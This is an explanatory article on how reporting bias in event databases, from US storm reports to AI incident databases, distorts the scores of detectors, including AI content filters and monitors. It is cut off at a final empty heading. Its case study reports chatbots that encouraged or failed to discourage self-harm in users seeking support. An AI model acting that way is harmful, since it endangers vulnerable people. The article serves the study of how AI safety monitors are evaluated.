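# Reporting bias in event databases used to test AI safety detectors

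## What event databases record and how detectors are scored against them

An event database is a collection of reports of things that have happened, such as hailstorms, floods or failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers often use one to test a detector, which is a system meant to raise an alarm when an event is happening or has happened, by counting how many alarms match entries in the database. The result is easy to interpret only if the database is complete, or at least equally incomplete everywhere, and few event databases are either. People file more reports where more people live, where the press takes an interest or where the law requires it. Such systematic differences are called reporting bias. Researchers disagree about how to deal with it. Some use the reports as they are, others want to change how institutions collect them, and others model the reporting process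 and try to correct for the bias.

In the United States, for example, an algorithm uses echoes from a network of Doppler radars to estimate whether a storm contains hail. If it flags large hail over empty farmland at three in the morning and nobody is outdoors to see whether any falls, no report enters the database. When a meteorologist later scores the algorithm against the reports, the alarm counts as false, even if hail fell.

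*Verification (with Low Population)*, a post from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), describes a similar case. Radar estimates of hail size traced storm tracks across the thinly populated Big Bend area of Texas, but reports from that vicinity came in only after staff had drawn the day's map. A tester using the map would have counted some alarms as false even though later reports supported them. The post also suggests that where a radar track starts among reports in a populated area and continues into an empty one, the storm probably kept producing hail. However, *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences* (McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues, 2021) notes that radar estimates of hail tend to over-predict, so an alarm without a report may also be a mistake.

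An event is something that happened in the world, whether or not anyone recorded it. In this case it is the hail, if there was any. A record is an entry in an event database, and the detector is the radar algorithm. Ground truth is the set of labels that the tester treats as correct, and despite its name it usually consists of records, not events. Meteorologists have long known that records can differ from events. The hail algorithm on the US radars went into service in autumn 1996, and *The WSR-88D hail detection algorithm* (Witt, 2000) reported a nationwide retest with special emphasis on limiting the effect of deficient ground truth.

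### The scoring table

A tester has to define what counts as an event before scoring anything. The World Meteorological Organization's guide *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) calls for an area, a period and an exact definition, for example more than 50 mm of rain in 24 hours. According to the guide, smaller areas make a forecast more useful but lead to fewer hits, more false alarms and more misses. Because nobody can verify a forecast without relevant observations, the guide also recommends at least one reliable observation site in every area, which a tester who relies on public reports may not have.

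The tester then sorts each combination of area and period into one of four cells. The labels below follow EUMeTrain's *What is a contingency table?*, a training page for forecasters, except that "record" replaces "occurrence".

| | Record | No record |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a: hit | b: false alarm |
| No alarm | c: miss | d: correct non-event |

Testers often substitute records for occurrences, treating the absence of a record as an observation of no event even though no one has made that observation. WMO's guide similarly treats the absence of a warning as a forecast of no severe weather, but this is reasonable because the forecaster decides whether to warn.

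Four measures can be calculated from the table. Most have different names in machine learning and meteorology. The training slides of UCAR (2018), a consortium of US universities for atmospheric research, give the formulas under the meteorological names. The last column uses invented counts: 60 hits, 40 false alarms, 20 misses and 880 correct non-events.

| Measure | Formula | Meteorologists' name | Example |
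|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | a/(a+c) | Probability of detection, or hit rate | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Precision | a/(a+b) | One minus the false alarm ratio | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | b/(b+d) | False alarm rate, or probability of false detection | 40/920 = 0.04 |
| Critical success index | a/(a+b+c) | Critical success index, or threat score | 60/120 = 0.50 |

The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse. The ratio is the share of alarms that have no matching record, and the rate is the share of cells without a recorded event in which the detector raised an alarm. In the example, the ratio is 40% and the rate is about 4%. The rate depends heavily on d, the number of correct non-events, which depends on how finely the tester divides the map and the calendar. If a finer division raised d from 880 to 8,880 and left the other counts unchanged, the rate would fall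 below 0.5%, although the detector had not improved.

The critical success index avoids this problem by leaving d out. But the tutorial of 4IWVM (2009), an international workshop on verification methods, notes that the index varies with how common the event is, so scores from a hail-prone region and one where hail is rare are not directly comparable. The tutorial adds that a forecaster can improve the false alarm rate by raising fewer alarms. For such reasons, WMO advises testers to use at least two complementary scores.

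### The databases and who fills them

US storm reports exist in several versions. A local storm report is the first notice a National Weather Service forecast office sends out about hail, wind damage or a tornado. According to NWS Reno's *How Are National Weather Service Storm Reports Used?* (2016), forecasters use these reports immediately to decide whether to update a forecast or issue a statement. The Storm Prediction Center, the agency's national centre for severe storms, publishes preliminary files of reports. *Storm Data*, the official publication, and its underlying Storm Events Database follow several months later.

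The National Weather Service's *Storm Data Preparation* (2021) sets out the rules for the official version. *Storm Data* covers weather intense enough to cause deaths, injuries, significant damage or disruption to commerce. It also covers unusual weather that attracts media attention, such as snow flurries in South Florida, so media attention is partly an official criterion for inclusion. Staff at the forecast offices enter each event and choose its source from a list of more than forty, including trained spotters, police, lifeguards, insurance companies and social media. The agency warns that information from outside sources may be unverified, but it uses *Storm Data* to verify its own forecasts and warnings in some programmes. Under the rules, staff also compare reports with radar data and adjust the event times accordingly, so the ground truth is not wholly independent of a radar algorithm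 tested against it.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and editors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues), written by its editors, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. At least one outside report must support each incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports, from correspondence between the database and its contributors, that contributors submit mostly news articles, which they usually come across in their reading.

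The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on automation instead for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and large language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated content. With this method, AIM had gathered about ten times as many entries as the AIID by 2026.

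The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) also indexes public reports. Paeth and colleagues group it with AIM as a project that covers similar material by different methods.

### How incident records serve to test AI safety detectors

An AI safety detector is software for identifying harmful AI behaviour. Some detectors are content filters, which screen user inputs and model outputs. Others are guardrails, which check inputs and outputs against a set of rules, or monitors, which track an AI agent's actions as it carries out a task. Incident records can be used to test these detectors in two ways.

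The more direct way is to replay reported cases. The tester reconstructs the conversation or sequence of actions behind a record, feeds it to the detector and notes whether an alarm follows. Every replayed case is a recorded harm, so replay fills only the hit and miss cells of the table. The tester can calculate recall from those cells, but needs harmless cases from elsewhere to calculate precision and the false positive rate. Replay also requires enough detail to reconstruct the case, which press accounts often omit. Paeth and colleagues observe that reports of self-driving car accidents frequently lack any technical detail that would distinguish one from another.

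The other way is to count incidents before and after a safeguard comes into use. Here the count serves as a yardstick for the safeguard as a whole, with no individual alarms to match. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as a product:

records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations held or miles driven. Reporting probability is the chance that an event of a given kind, place and time is recorded. A safeguard is meant to lower the rate of harm per opportunity, but the number of recorded events can also rise or fall because exposure or reporting probability changes.

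Their case study concerns chatbots in the United States that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users who seek support. Matching incidents in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. Over the same period, they estimate that conversations in which users sought such support grew from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to a third. They read this fall as a sign that safeguards were working, although the incident count alone would suggest the opposite. Their reading depends on figures that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published about its own models, which they extended to competing products. They rate their confidence as medium.

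### Six filters between a harm and a record

Reporting probability has an internal structure. Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters, in this order:

1. Detection: the harm occurs and is detectable.
2. Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure.
3. Recording: someone creates a record of the harm, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
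5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

In the third and fourth steps, "record" means any trace of the harm, such as a police file or a server log; the database entry comes only at the end. Biases at the filters multiply. If nine in ten harms of one kind pass each filter, about 53% reach the database (0.9 to the sixth power). If half of another kind pass each filter, fewer than 2% do. The first kind is 34 times as likely to appear in the database, even though the pass rates differ by less than a factor of two at every step.

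A fatal collision of a self-driving car is one of the authors' examples of a harm with a high chance of inclusion. A death on a public road is hard to overlook, and it is easy to attribute to an AI system if the car was driving itself. The police and the regulator that investigates the crash keep files on it. Journalists report the investigation, so AIM's news feed and the AIID's contributors are very unlikely to miss the crash, and a death that implicates an AI system fits both definitions.

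Their contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees one refusal, and the pattern becomes visible only across many applications, so most of the harm is never detected. An applicant who did suspect something would struggle to tell how much of the refusal was due to the model and how much to the lender's staff. No claimant has the money to force the lender to disclose its logs, and no journalist writes about the case. Even if a local newspaper had reported it, someone would have had to find the article and submit it to the database. Eventually the lender replaces the system, and the harm leaves no record.

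Both cases are illustrations, and the ranking of kinds of harm is based on argument instead of measured pass rates. The order of the filters is still useful because it shows where a remedy could act. For example, a law requiring companies to report harms acts on disclosure and does nothing about a harm that nobody has noticed.

### Missing, false, duplicated and misgraded records

If a harm fails at any filter, the database has no record of it. The scoring table then counts a detector's correct flag as a false alarm, and a failure to flag the harm as a correct non-event. Missing records can reverse the ranking of two detectors.

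False records describe events that did not happen. McGovern and colleagues describe how someone hacked mPING, a service through which the public submits weather observations, and entered a line of wind reports along the Alabama border. They also cite an estimate that around 10% of weather-related insurance claims are fraudulent, and such claims can enter severe weather databases. A detector that correctly reports no event is then scored as having missed one. The AIID probably contains some false records too, because its definition includes alleged harms, but a stricter rule would exclude true allegations that nobody has yet proved.

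A database may contain several entries for one event. AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so related articles that appear further apart may become separate incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives (articles about a general pattern), three individual cases remained. In a replay test, each duplicate would count as another hit or miss, so the most publicised cases would have the most weight. To limit duplicates in weather records, the National Weather Service tells staff to enter a continuous swath of hail damage as a single event.

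Conversely, one entry can cover many harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. Paeth and colleagues see no clear way to choose between recording the whole affair as one incident and recording a separate incident for each family.

Misgraded records refer to a real event but give the wrong size, time or place. McGovern and colleagues show that people tend to overestimate wind speed and report it in multiples of five. If the threshold for an event is 30 knots, one of the values in WMO's guide, an observer who rounds a 28-knot gust up to 30 records an event, and a detector that measured the gust correctly is scored as missing it. An error in time can count against a detector twice. If the record has the wrong date, the correct alarm counts as false because no record matches it on that day, and the record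 counts as a miss because the detector raised no alarm on the recorded date.

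## How missing and uneven records change a detector's score

Missing records are harder to notice than false or misdated ones, because a tester cannot inspect an entry that does not exist. If every event has the same chance of entering the database, however small, measured recall stays correct on average but measured precision falls. If the chances differ between events, the worse of two detectors can score higher on both measures.

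### Recall

Let r be the probability that an event is reported and d the probability that the detector flags it. (In the scoring table, d stood for correct non-events.) Assume for now that reporting and detection are independent within a group of similar events, such as hailstorms of about the same size in similar places. Within that group, an event the detector flags is then as likely to have a record as one it misses.

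True recall is the average of d over all events. A tester who relies on the database sees a hit only if someone reported the event and the detector also flagged it, which has probability r × d. Over a large number of events, measured recall is therefore the average of r × d divided by the average of r. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This gives:

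measured recall = true recall + Cov(r, d) / mean r

If reporting is uniform, the covariance is zero and measured recall equals true recall, even if only a tenth of events have records. A smaller database does make the estimate noisier. For a recall of 0.65, the standard error is about two percentage points with 600 records and about six with 60.

When reporting is uneven, measured recall is too high for a detector that does best on the events people report most, because the covariance between reporting and detection is positive, and too low for one that does best on the events people report least. The bias depends only on the ratios between reporting probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 in two regions produce the same bias as 0.09 and 0.03.

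Survey statisticians have a formula of the same form for nonresponse. Flygare and Hedlin's *Empirical Study on the Size of Nonresponse Bias* explains that the bias in a survey average depends on the average propensity to respond and on the covariance between that propensity and the quantity of interest. Evidence from surveys suggests that a low response rate alone is a poor guide to bias. The US National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between nonresponse rates and measures of bias. It also cites a comparison of two surveys with response rates of 25% and 50%, whose results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 cases.

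The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Volunteers are more likely than non-volunteers to respond to surveys on volunteering, and the National Research Council notes that this holds even within demographic groups, so the usual statistical adjustments cannot remove the bias. Hail size could cause a similar bias. Hales (1987), in *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program*, argued that the most severe events are more likely than marginal ones to reach the database, especially where few people live. If severe events are also easier to detect, flagged events are more likely to have records, even within a single county, and measured recall is too high.

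Hales proposed a separate score for significant events, such as hail at least two inches across, because whether they are reported should depend less on how many people live nearby. About 12% of the events recorded between 1982 and 1985 qualified. This score reduces the bias, but it uses fewer events and doesn't measure the detector's performance on smaller storms.

### Precision

The denominator of precision is the number of alarms, which does not depend on reporting. The numerator does, because a correct alarm counts as correct only if the event has a record. The result is:

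measured precision = true precision × average r among correctly flagged events

A detector with a true precision of 0.8 has a measured precision of 0.4 if half of all events go unreported, even if the missing reports are spread evenly. *Verified Weather Warnings*, from the North Dakota Department of Water Resources (2014), reports that 9,908 of 18,550 severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings in the United States in one year were verified, meaning that a spotter saw severe weather and reported it. Measured precision was 0.53. The department argues that the true share of false alarms was much lower than this implies, because many events go unreported. True precision was 0.76 if 70% of the correct warnings led to a report, and 1.0 if only 53% did.

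Uniform under-reporting lowers every detector's measured precision by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. However, the score cannot be read as an absolute figure. A regulator that required a precision of at least 0.7 might reject a detector whose true precision meets that standard.

Researchers still use storm reports to test new systems. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), a benchmark for weather models, compares the predicted area of severe weather with storm reports to count hits and misses. For the false alarm ratio, it smooths the reports with a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function that spreads each report over its surroundings, so an alarm close to a report can count as correct. Smoothing can fill small gaps between reports, but it does little for a region that nobody reports from.

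### Two detectors whose order reverses

Suppose a tester divides a region and a season into 10,000 cells, 1,000 of which contain an event. Half of the events are in well-covered places, where r is 0.9, and half are in poorly covered places, where r is 0.3, so the database holds 600 records. Detector A flags 80% of the events in well-covered places and 40% of those in poorly covered places. Detector B flags 60% and 70%, respectively.

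| | Events | Records | Events A flags | Of these, with a record | Events B flags | Of these, with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 500 | 450 | 400 | 360 | 300 | 270 |
| Poorly covered | 500 | 150 | 200 | 60 | 350 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 420 | 650 | 375 |

Each detector also raises 200 alarms in cells where nothing happened, so A raises 800 alarms in all and B raises 850. The scores are as follows.

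| Measure | A, true | A, measured | B, true | B, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 600/1,000 = 0.60 | 420/600 = 0.70 | 650/1,000 = 0.65 | 375/600 = 0.625 |
| Precision | 600/800 = 0.75 | 420/800 = 0.525 | 650/850 = 0.76 | 375/850 = 0.44 |
| False positive rate | 200/9,000 = 0.022 | 380/9,400 = 0.040 | 200/9,000 = 0.022 | 475/9,400 = 0.051 |

B has better recall and slightly better precision, but a tester who relies on the records would choose A. A even appears to have a lower false positive rate, although the true rates are equal.

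The formulas explain the reversal. The mean of r is 0.6. For A, the covariance of r and d is 0.06, which adds 0.06/0.6 = 0.10 to measured recall. For B, the covariance is −0.015, which subtracts 0.025. The average r among correctly flagged events is 0.70 for A and 0.58 for B, so B's measured precision falls more. Half of the events happen in well-covered places, but three quarters of the records come from there, so measured recall gives extra weight to the places where A performs best.

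A ratio smaller than three to one can also reverse the ranking. With these detection rates, A overtakes B on measured recall when events in well-covered places are more than 1.5 times as likely to have a record as events elsewhere. For precision, a ratio of 1.1 is enough because the detectors' true precision values are so close. Ratios of this size occur in practice. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias* (2019) estimates that people reported more than 90% of tornadoes within 5 km of a large city, but only about 45% of all tornadoes in the central United States.

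The detection rates, however, are invented, and they matter as much as the reporting. The gap between two detectors in measured recall equals the true gap plus the difference between their covariance terms. The ranking of A and B reverses because they have different strengths. Two versions of one algorithm may well have the same strengths and weaknesses, and then the covariance terms nearly cancel and the comparison is sound even though both scores are wrong.

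### A correction that depends on even reporting

Machine learning researchers study a similar problem called positive-unlabelled learning, in which some positive cases are labelled and all other cases, positive or negative, are not. They often assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the positives, which is known as the "selected completely at random" assumption. For an event database, this means assuming that every event is equally likely to be reported.

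Under that assumption, Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, show how to recover precision from three quantities:

precision = share of cells with an event × recall / share of cells flagged

The tester can estimate recall from the records and count the flagged cells, but needs another source for the share of cells that contain an event. If reporting were uniform in the example, B's measured recall would average 0.65 and the formula would give the correct precision, 0.10 × 0.65/0.085 = 0.76.

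When reporting is uneven, as in the example, the error in recall causes an error in precision. The formula gives A a precision of 0.10 × 0.70/0.08 = 0.875, well above the true 0.75, and gives B 0.735. Both figures are closer to the true values than the uncorrected ones, but A still scores higher than B.

Researchers do not always mention the assumption of random selection. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 articles that proposed methods for positive-unlabelled data. Most tested their methods by hiding some labels in fully labelled data, so they could check the results. Five reported an F-measure, which combines precision and recall, using only data in which the true labels of the unlabelled cases were unknown. None of the five noted that the figure was an estimate that depended on random selection.

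### Detectors trained on the same records

The covariance is likely to be positive if the developers trained the detector on the same database that the tester uses. McGovern and colleagues warn that a model trained on hail reports may predict too much hail in cities and too little in the countryside. Such a model would miss hail in the same places where the test data lacks reports.

Saunders and Freitas explain that when a standard classifier treats unlabelled cases as negative, it learns the probability that a case is labelled instead of the probability that it is positive. If labelling is random, the two probabilities differ by a constant factor, so the classifier still ranks cases correctly. Otherwise, it can learn the chance of hail multiplied by the chance that somebody reports it.

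In an extreme case, a detector could score well without any skill. Suppose that 1,000 storms pass over towns and 1,000 over open country, and half of the storms in each group produce hail. As before, r is 0.9 in the towns and 0.3 in the country. If a detector has learned only to recognise towns, it flags all 1,000 storms there. Its true recall and precision are both 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. But against the records, the town detector has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.45, while the coin toss has 0.50 and 0.30.

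Developers usually hold back part of their data to check that a model has not just memorised its training examples. This test does not reveal the effect of missing records, because the held-back data has the same gaps.

Forecasters can also adapt their warnings to the records. Hales pointed out that a forecast office could raise its apparent skill by issuing fewer warnings for counties that produce few reports, and some meteorologists confirmed to him that they considered how likely a report was. A rural county would then get fewer warnings than a city facing the same storms.

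### False records

False records change recall in a different way. Let β be the share of records that describe real events. If the real records are a random sample of events and the false ones a random sample of non-events, the result of Jain and colleagues is:

measured recall = β × true recall + (1 − β) × false positive rate

If a detector has a true recall of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and one record in ten is false, its measured recall is 0.587. If two detectors have the same false positive rate, false records narrow the gap in recall between them but cannot reverse it. If the rates differ, the detector that raises more false alarms gains an advantage in measured recall, because some of those alarms match false records.

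False records are unlikely to be random. Someone who invents a hail claim has reason to choose a stormy day, when a radar algorithm may also have raised a false alarm. The tester then counts that false alarm as a hit, so false records of this kind can raise recall and precision instead of lowering them.

### Alarms that influence reporting

So far reporting has not depended on the alarm itself. In practice an alarm can prompt someone to look for an event, and the assumption of independence then fails even if all events are alike. Let r₁ be the reporting probability of a flagged event and r₀ that of a missed one. Then:

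measured recall = recall × r₁ / (recall × r₁ + (1 − recall) × r₀)

A detector with a true recall of 0.60 and a true precision of 0.75, in a region where people report 30% of events, would have a measured recall of 0.60 and a measured precision of 0.225. Suppose staff then start telephoning the area after every alarm. This raises r₁, the reporting rate for events that triggered an alarm, to 0.9, while r₀, the rate for events that didn't, stays at 0.3. Although the detector hasn't changed, its measured precision rises to 0.675, which is closer to the true value, and its measured recall rises to 0.54/0.66 = 0.82, which is further from it.

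Hales describes a forecast office in Oklahoma City that searched for reports after storms but contacted only the counties it had warned. If it had also called a random sample of unwarned counties, the bias in recall would have been smaller.

Repeated reports can add to the effect. In an example from NSSL, an office adds one hit to its statistics for each report inside the warned area, so a single warning with seven reports counts as seven hits. The National Weather Service filters out reports within 10 miles and 15 minutes of each other, but NSSL argues that this does not fully solve the problem. An office that searches warned areas thoroughly can still collect many hits from one storm, while a storm it missed may contribute one report or none.

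An AI company would create the same loop if it reviewed only the conversations its content filter had flagged and recorded the harms it found there. A filter can also prevent records by blocking the harmful outputs it flags. Users never see those outputs and can't report them, so the incidents that reach a database are mostly those the filter missed. Testing the same filter on those incidents would give a recall close to zero, however many harmful outputs it had blocked.

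### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a definitive test, but often only some patients receive the definitive one. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues give several reasons in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. After a scan for distant tumours, doctors can take a biopsy only where the scan shows a suspicious spot. Angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of blood vessels, carries risks that are hard to justify for patients who are probably healthy. People with a positive result are therefore more likely to receive the definitive test.

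Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, works through a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A new test is positive for 80 of the sick people and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 80% and its specificity (one minus the false positive rate) is 90%. Doctors verify all 170 positive results but only a tenth of the 830 negative ones, and find two sick people among those 83. If researchers count only the verified people, sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, and specificity 81/171, or 47%. The formula for alarms that influence reporting gives the same sensitivity when r₁ = 1 and r₀ = 0.1.

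Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction assumes that people with the same test result are chosen at random to receive the definitive test. Two of the 83 verified negatives were sick, so under that assumption about 20 of all 830 negatives were sick, and sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who had stress echocardiography, an ultrasound test for heart disease. Doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results by angiography but only 6.9% of the negative ones. The correction lowers the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%. The lower figure depends on 28 patients with verified negative results, 15 of whom had the disease. If doctors chose those 28 because they looked ill, the true sensitivity is higher. Without any assumption about the unverified patients, sensitivity could be anywhere from about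 10% to 83%.

Medical researchers who leave out unverified patients still get the correct precision, provided that verification depends only on the test result. Testers who use an event database usually keep unverified alarms and count them as false, which also distorts precision. In medical studies, the definitive test identifies healthy people as well as sick ones, whereas event databases rarely record that someone looked and found nothing. To use the method of Begg and Greenes, a tester would have to check a sample of cases with alarms and a sample without.

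Checks on a detector's results have to use the same standard whether or not it raised an alarm. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test meant to rule out elbow fractures. Patients who tested positive were to have an X-ray, while those who tested negative got a follow-up phone call. When the test was judged against X-rays alone, fewer than the desired 97% of negative results were correct. A tester of hail detectors would make a similar mistake by sending surveyors to places with an alarm and relying on volunteers everywhere else.

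### What the choice of method depends on

A tester with a real database does not know r, or how well the detector does on events that nobody reported. Whether to use the reports as they are, change how institutions collect them or correct for the gaps, for example by weighting, depends on four questions:

- How uneven is reporting? The ratios of 1.1 and 1.5 in the example are small, but they apply only to detectors with very different strengths.
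- Can anyone measure the unevenness, given that the events needed to measure it are the ones without records?
- Do AI incident databases have the same patterns as weather records, although they depend on journalists and volunteers instead of storm spotters?
- Is the bias large enough to change the verdict on an AI safety detector, either by reversing its rank against a rival or by moving it across a threshold for use?

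## The view that existing reports are good enough for comparison

Most researchers who test detectors against reports know that the reports are incomplete. Those who use them anyway usually argue that a score may be wrong in absolute terms but can still show which of two models is better or whether a kind of harm is becoming more common. Weather researchers use this reasoning to compare models scored on the same reports, and analysts of AI incidents use it to compare two periods in the same database.

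### Storm reports as the best available data

In *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2020) trained three kinds of machine learning model on forecasts from an experimental US system that runs 18 slightly different simulations of the next few hours. They drew a region around each simulated storm to cover its possible positions over 30 minutes, and the models estimated the probability that the region would contain a report of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. They used forecasts from 81 days and held back 16 of those days for testing. For comparison, they scored a simpler method based only on how strongly the simulated storm's updraught rotated.

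They call storm reports "the best available verification database for individual severe weather hazards", while acknowledging that the reports contain errors. They mention radar measurements of rotation as an alternative, but say these have limitations too. They add that many earlier studies used the reports and that official evaluations of US warnings rely on them. This common use makes studies easier to compare without making the reports more accurate.

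Flora and colleagues also argue that their scores probably understate the models' skill, because correct forecasts of unreported events count as false alarms. This argument holds for precision but not for recall, because uneven reporting can raise recall.

All three machine learning models beat the simpler method for all three hazards. The three scored similarly, although logistic regression, the simplest of them, raised fewer false alarms in its most confident predictions. The researchers suggest that the other two models, both based on decision trees, were fitted too closely to labels with missing reports. They expect that the tree-based models would probably do best with better labels. They therefore trust the reports enough to conclude that machine learning beats the simpler method, but not to decide which machine learning model is best.

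### Time windows and coarse grids

Researchers also match forecasts to reports loosely to allow for errors in the records. Flora and colleagues accept any report from 15 minutes before the 30-minute forecast period to 15 minutes after it, so a hail report logged ten minutes late can still match. Their storm regions are larger than typical warning areas, which allows for some location errors, though a few reports still fell just outside the regions.

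*Generative ensemble deep learning severe weather prediction from a deterministic convection-allowing model* (Sha, Sobash and Gagne, 2023) uses a much coarser grid. Its models use the output of a US weather model to estimate the probability of severe weather in cells 80 km across over four-hour periods. The researchers assign each report to the nearest cell and count it in four successive hourly steps, from two hours before the report to one hour after it. They say this creates a "tolerance" for regional and population bias.

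There is some truth in this, because a single report is enough to mark a whole cell. If a cell contains n events and people report each one independently with probability r, the chance of at least one record is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With the reporting probabilities from the earlier two-detector example, 0.9 and 0.3, a well-covered cell is three times as likely to have a record as a poorly covered one when each contains one event. The ratio falls to 1.5 with three events per cell and to 1.2 with five. A coarse grid puts more events in each cell, so it can compensate for patchy reporting of a large outbreak.

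A coarse grid helps little when a hailstorm is isolated or the region is nearly empty. If each event has a 2% chance of being reported (r = 0.02), even five events leave a record only about 10% of the time. Reports are also not fully independent, since at night most potential observers in a cell are asleep at once. A coarse grid can also match an alarm to a report from a different storm tens of kilometres away, so some false alarms are counted as hits.

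The results of Sha and colleagues show the same limits. Parts of the West Coast and Pacific Northwest had too few reports for a local score, even after the researchers pooled each cell with its neighbours. In the Northeast, many wind reports do not come with gusts of at least 50 knots, the threshold for severe wind, so the reports make severe wind look more common than it is. The models take latitude and longitude as inputs, and the researchers warn that they can overfit this regional bias, which may explain why they scored well there. Pooling neighbouring cells can't correct the bias because it affects the whole region.

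The Brier skill score they chose offers better protection. It measures how much a model's probabilities improve on a reference forecast, here the frequency of reports at the same place, date and hour between 1986 and 2015. A model that had learned only how often each place files reports would score about zero. The protection weakens if reporting habits have changed since then, because a model trained on recent reports could beat the reference without forecasting the weather any better.

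### How Extreme Weather Bench uses reports

*Extreme Weather Bench* compares AI weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with HRES, a conventional high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its test cases date from 2020 to 2024. It uses storm reports only for days with widespread severe thunderstorms, and these reports come from the United States, Canada and Australia.

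The benchmark's developers count hits and misses but leave the other two cells of the scoring table empty, because a missing report does not prove that nothing happened. They calculate the false alarm ratio and the critical success index from the smoothed map of reports described earlier, so missing reports still affect those two scores.

They give every hail and tornado report ten times the usual weight to allow for sparse reporting outside the United States. This enlarges the area around an isolated report but adds nothing where there are no reports. They also assume that people report nearly all US tornadoes, but Flora and Potvin, who also worked on the benchmark, had earlier cited an estimate that more than half of tornadoes went unreported between 1975 and 2016.

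The developers advise users to compare models within a region and not to compare counts across regions. A severe day in Canada alone requires at least ten hail reports and one tornado report, whereas two reports of either kind are enough in Australia. One researcher collected the Australian reports by hand from news and social media and checked them against radar. The list of cases outside the United States is also incomplete, but the developers consider it sufficient for a useful baseline.

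On the smoothed maps, the AI models beat HRES on the false alarm ratio and the critical success index, but the differences were small when the developers counted individual reports. The AI models' lead is therefore clearest in the scores that count places without reports as having no severe weather. On days with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports, the AI models generally predicted too much severe weather.

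### When shared labels make a comparison fair

The two-detector example showed that faults in a shared set of labels affect two models equally only if both models have the same relation to reporting. The three weather studies meet this condition to different degrees.

Extreme Weather Bench comes closest, because its models forecast wind, temperature and humidity and so have had little chance to learn where people file reports. They can still differ in which regions they forecast best. Sha and colleagues trained all their models on the same reports and gave them the same coordinates, but a more flexible network may learn reporting habits better.

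The comparison in Flora and colleagues is less even because their machine learning models learned from reports, whereas the simpler method used reports only to set a threshold. Part of the models' advantage could come from predicting which storms people report. Their inputs exclude latitude and longitude but include the forecast's start time, which could indicate whether observers are awake. For wind, however, the large advantage also has a physical explanation, because storms that do not rotate often produce severe wind and the simpler method measures only rotation. Reporting bias is more likely to have exaggerated the advantage than to have created it.

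A tester can check for a reversal by scoring well-covered and poorly covered places separately. If reporting is even within each group and one detector has higher recall in both, uneven reporting between the groups cannot reverse the detectors' order. This check would have exposed the problem in the earlier example, where A did better in well-covered places and B in poorly covered ones. The check requires at least some reports from the poorly covered places. Flora and colleagues did not score regions separately, which they list as a limitation of their study.

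### Incident counts as lower bounds

Mengesha and colleagues treat a database's count of AI incidents as a lower bound, because the true number of harms cannot be smaller than the number recorded. They consider under-reporting so severe that the count is still a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, even though duplicates and other errors can inflate it.

A lower bound on a detector's failures can be useful. If a content filter misses twelve recorded harms in a replay test, it fails on at least twelve harms, however many others went unreported. But this count does not show the filter's failure rate.

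Lower bounds for two years also do not limit how much the true number of harms changed. If at least two harms occurred in one year and at least twelve in the next, the true number may still have fallen.

The records must also describe the harm in question. For their case study of chatbots and self-harm, the researchers had a language model estimate how many harms each AIID entry described. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries about general patterns caused almost all of the increase. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That figure counts people at risk, not people who received a harmful reply, so a total that includes it is no longer a safe minimum. The researchers call these figures unrepresentative and use other sources for their main estimate.

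### Separating harm from exposure

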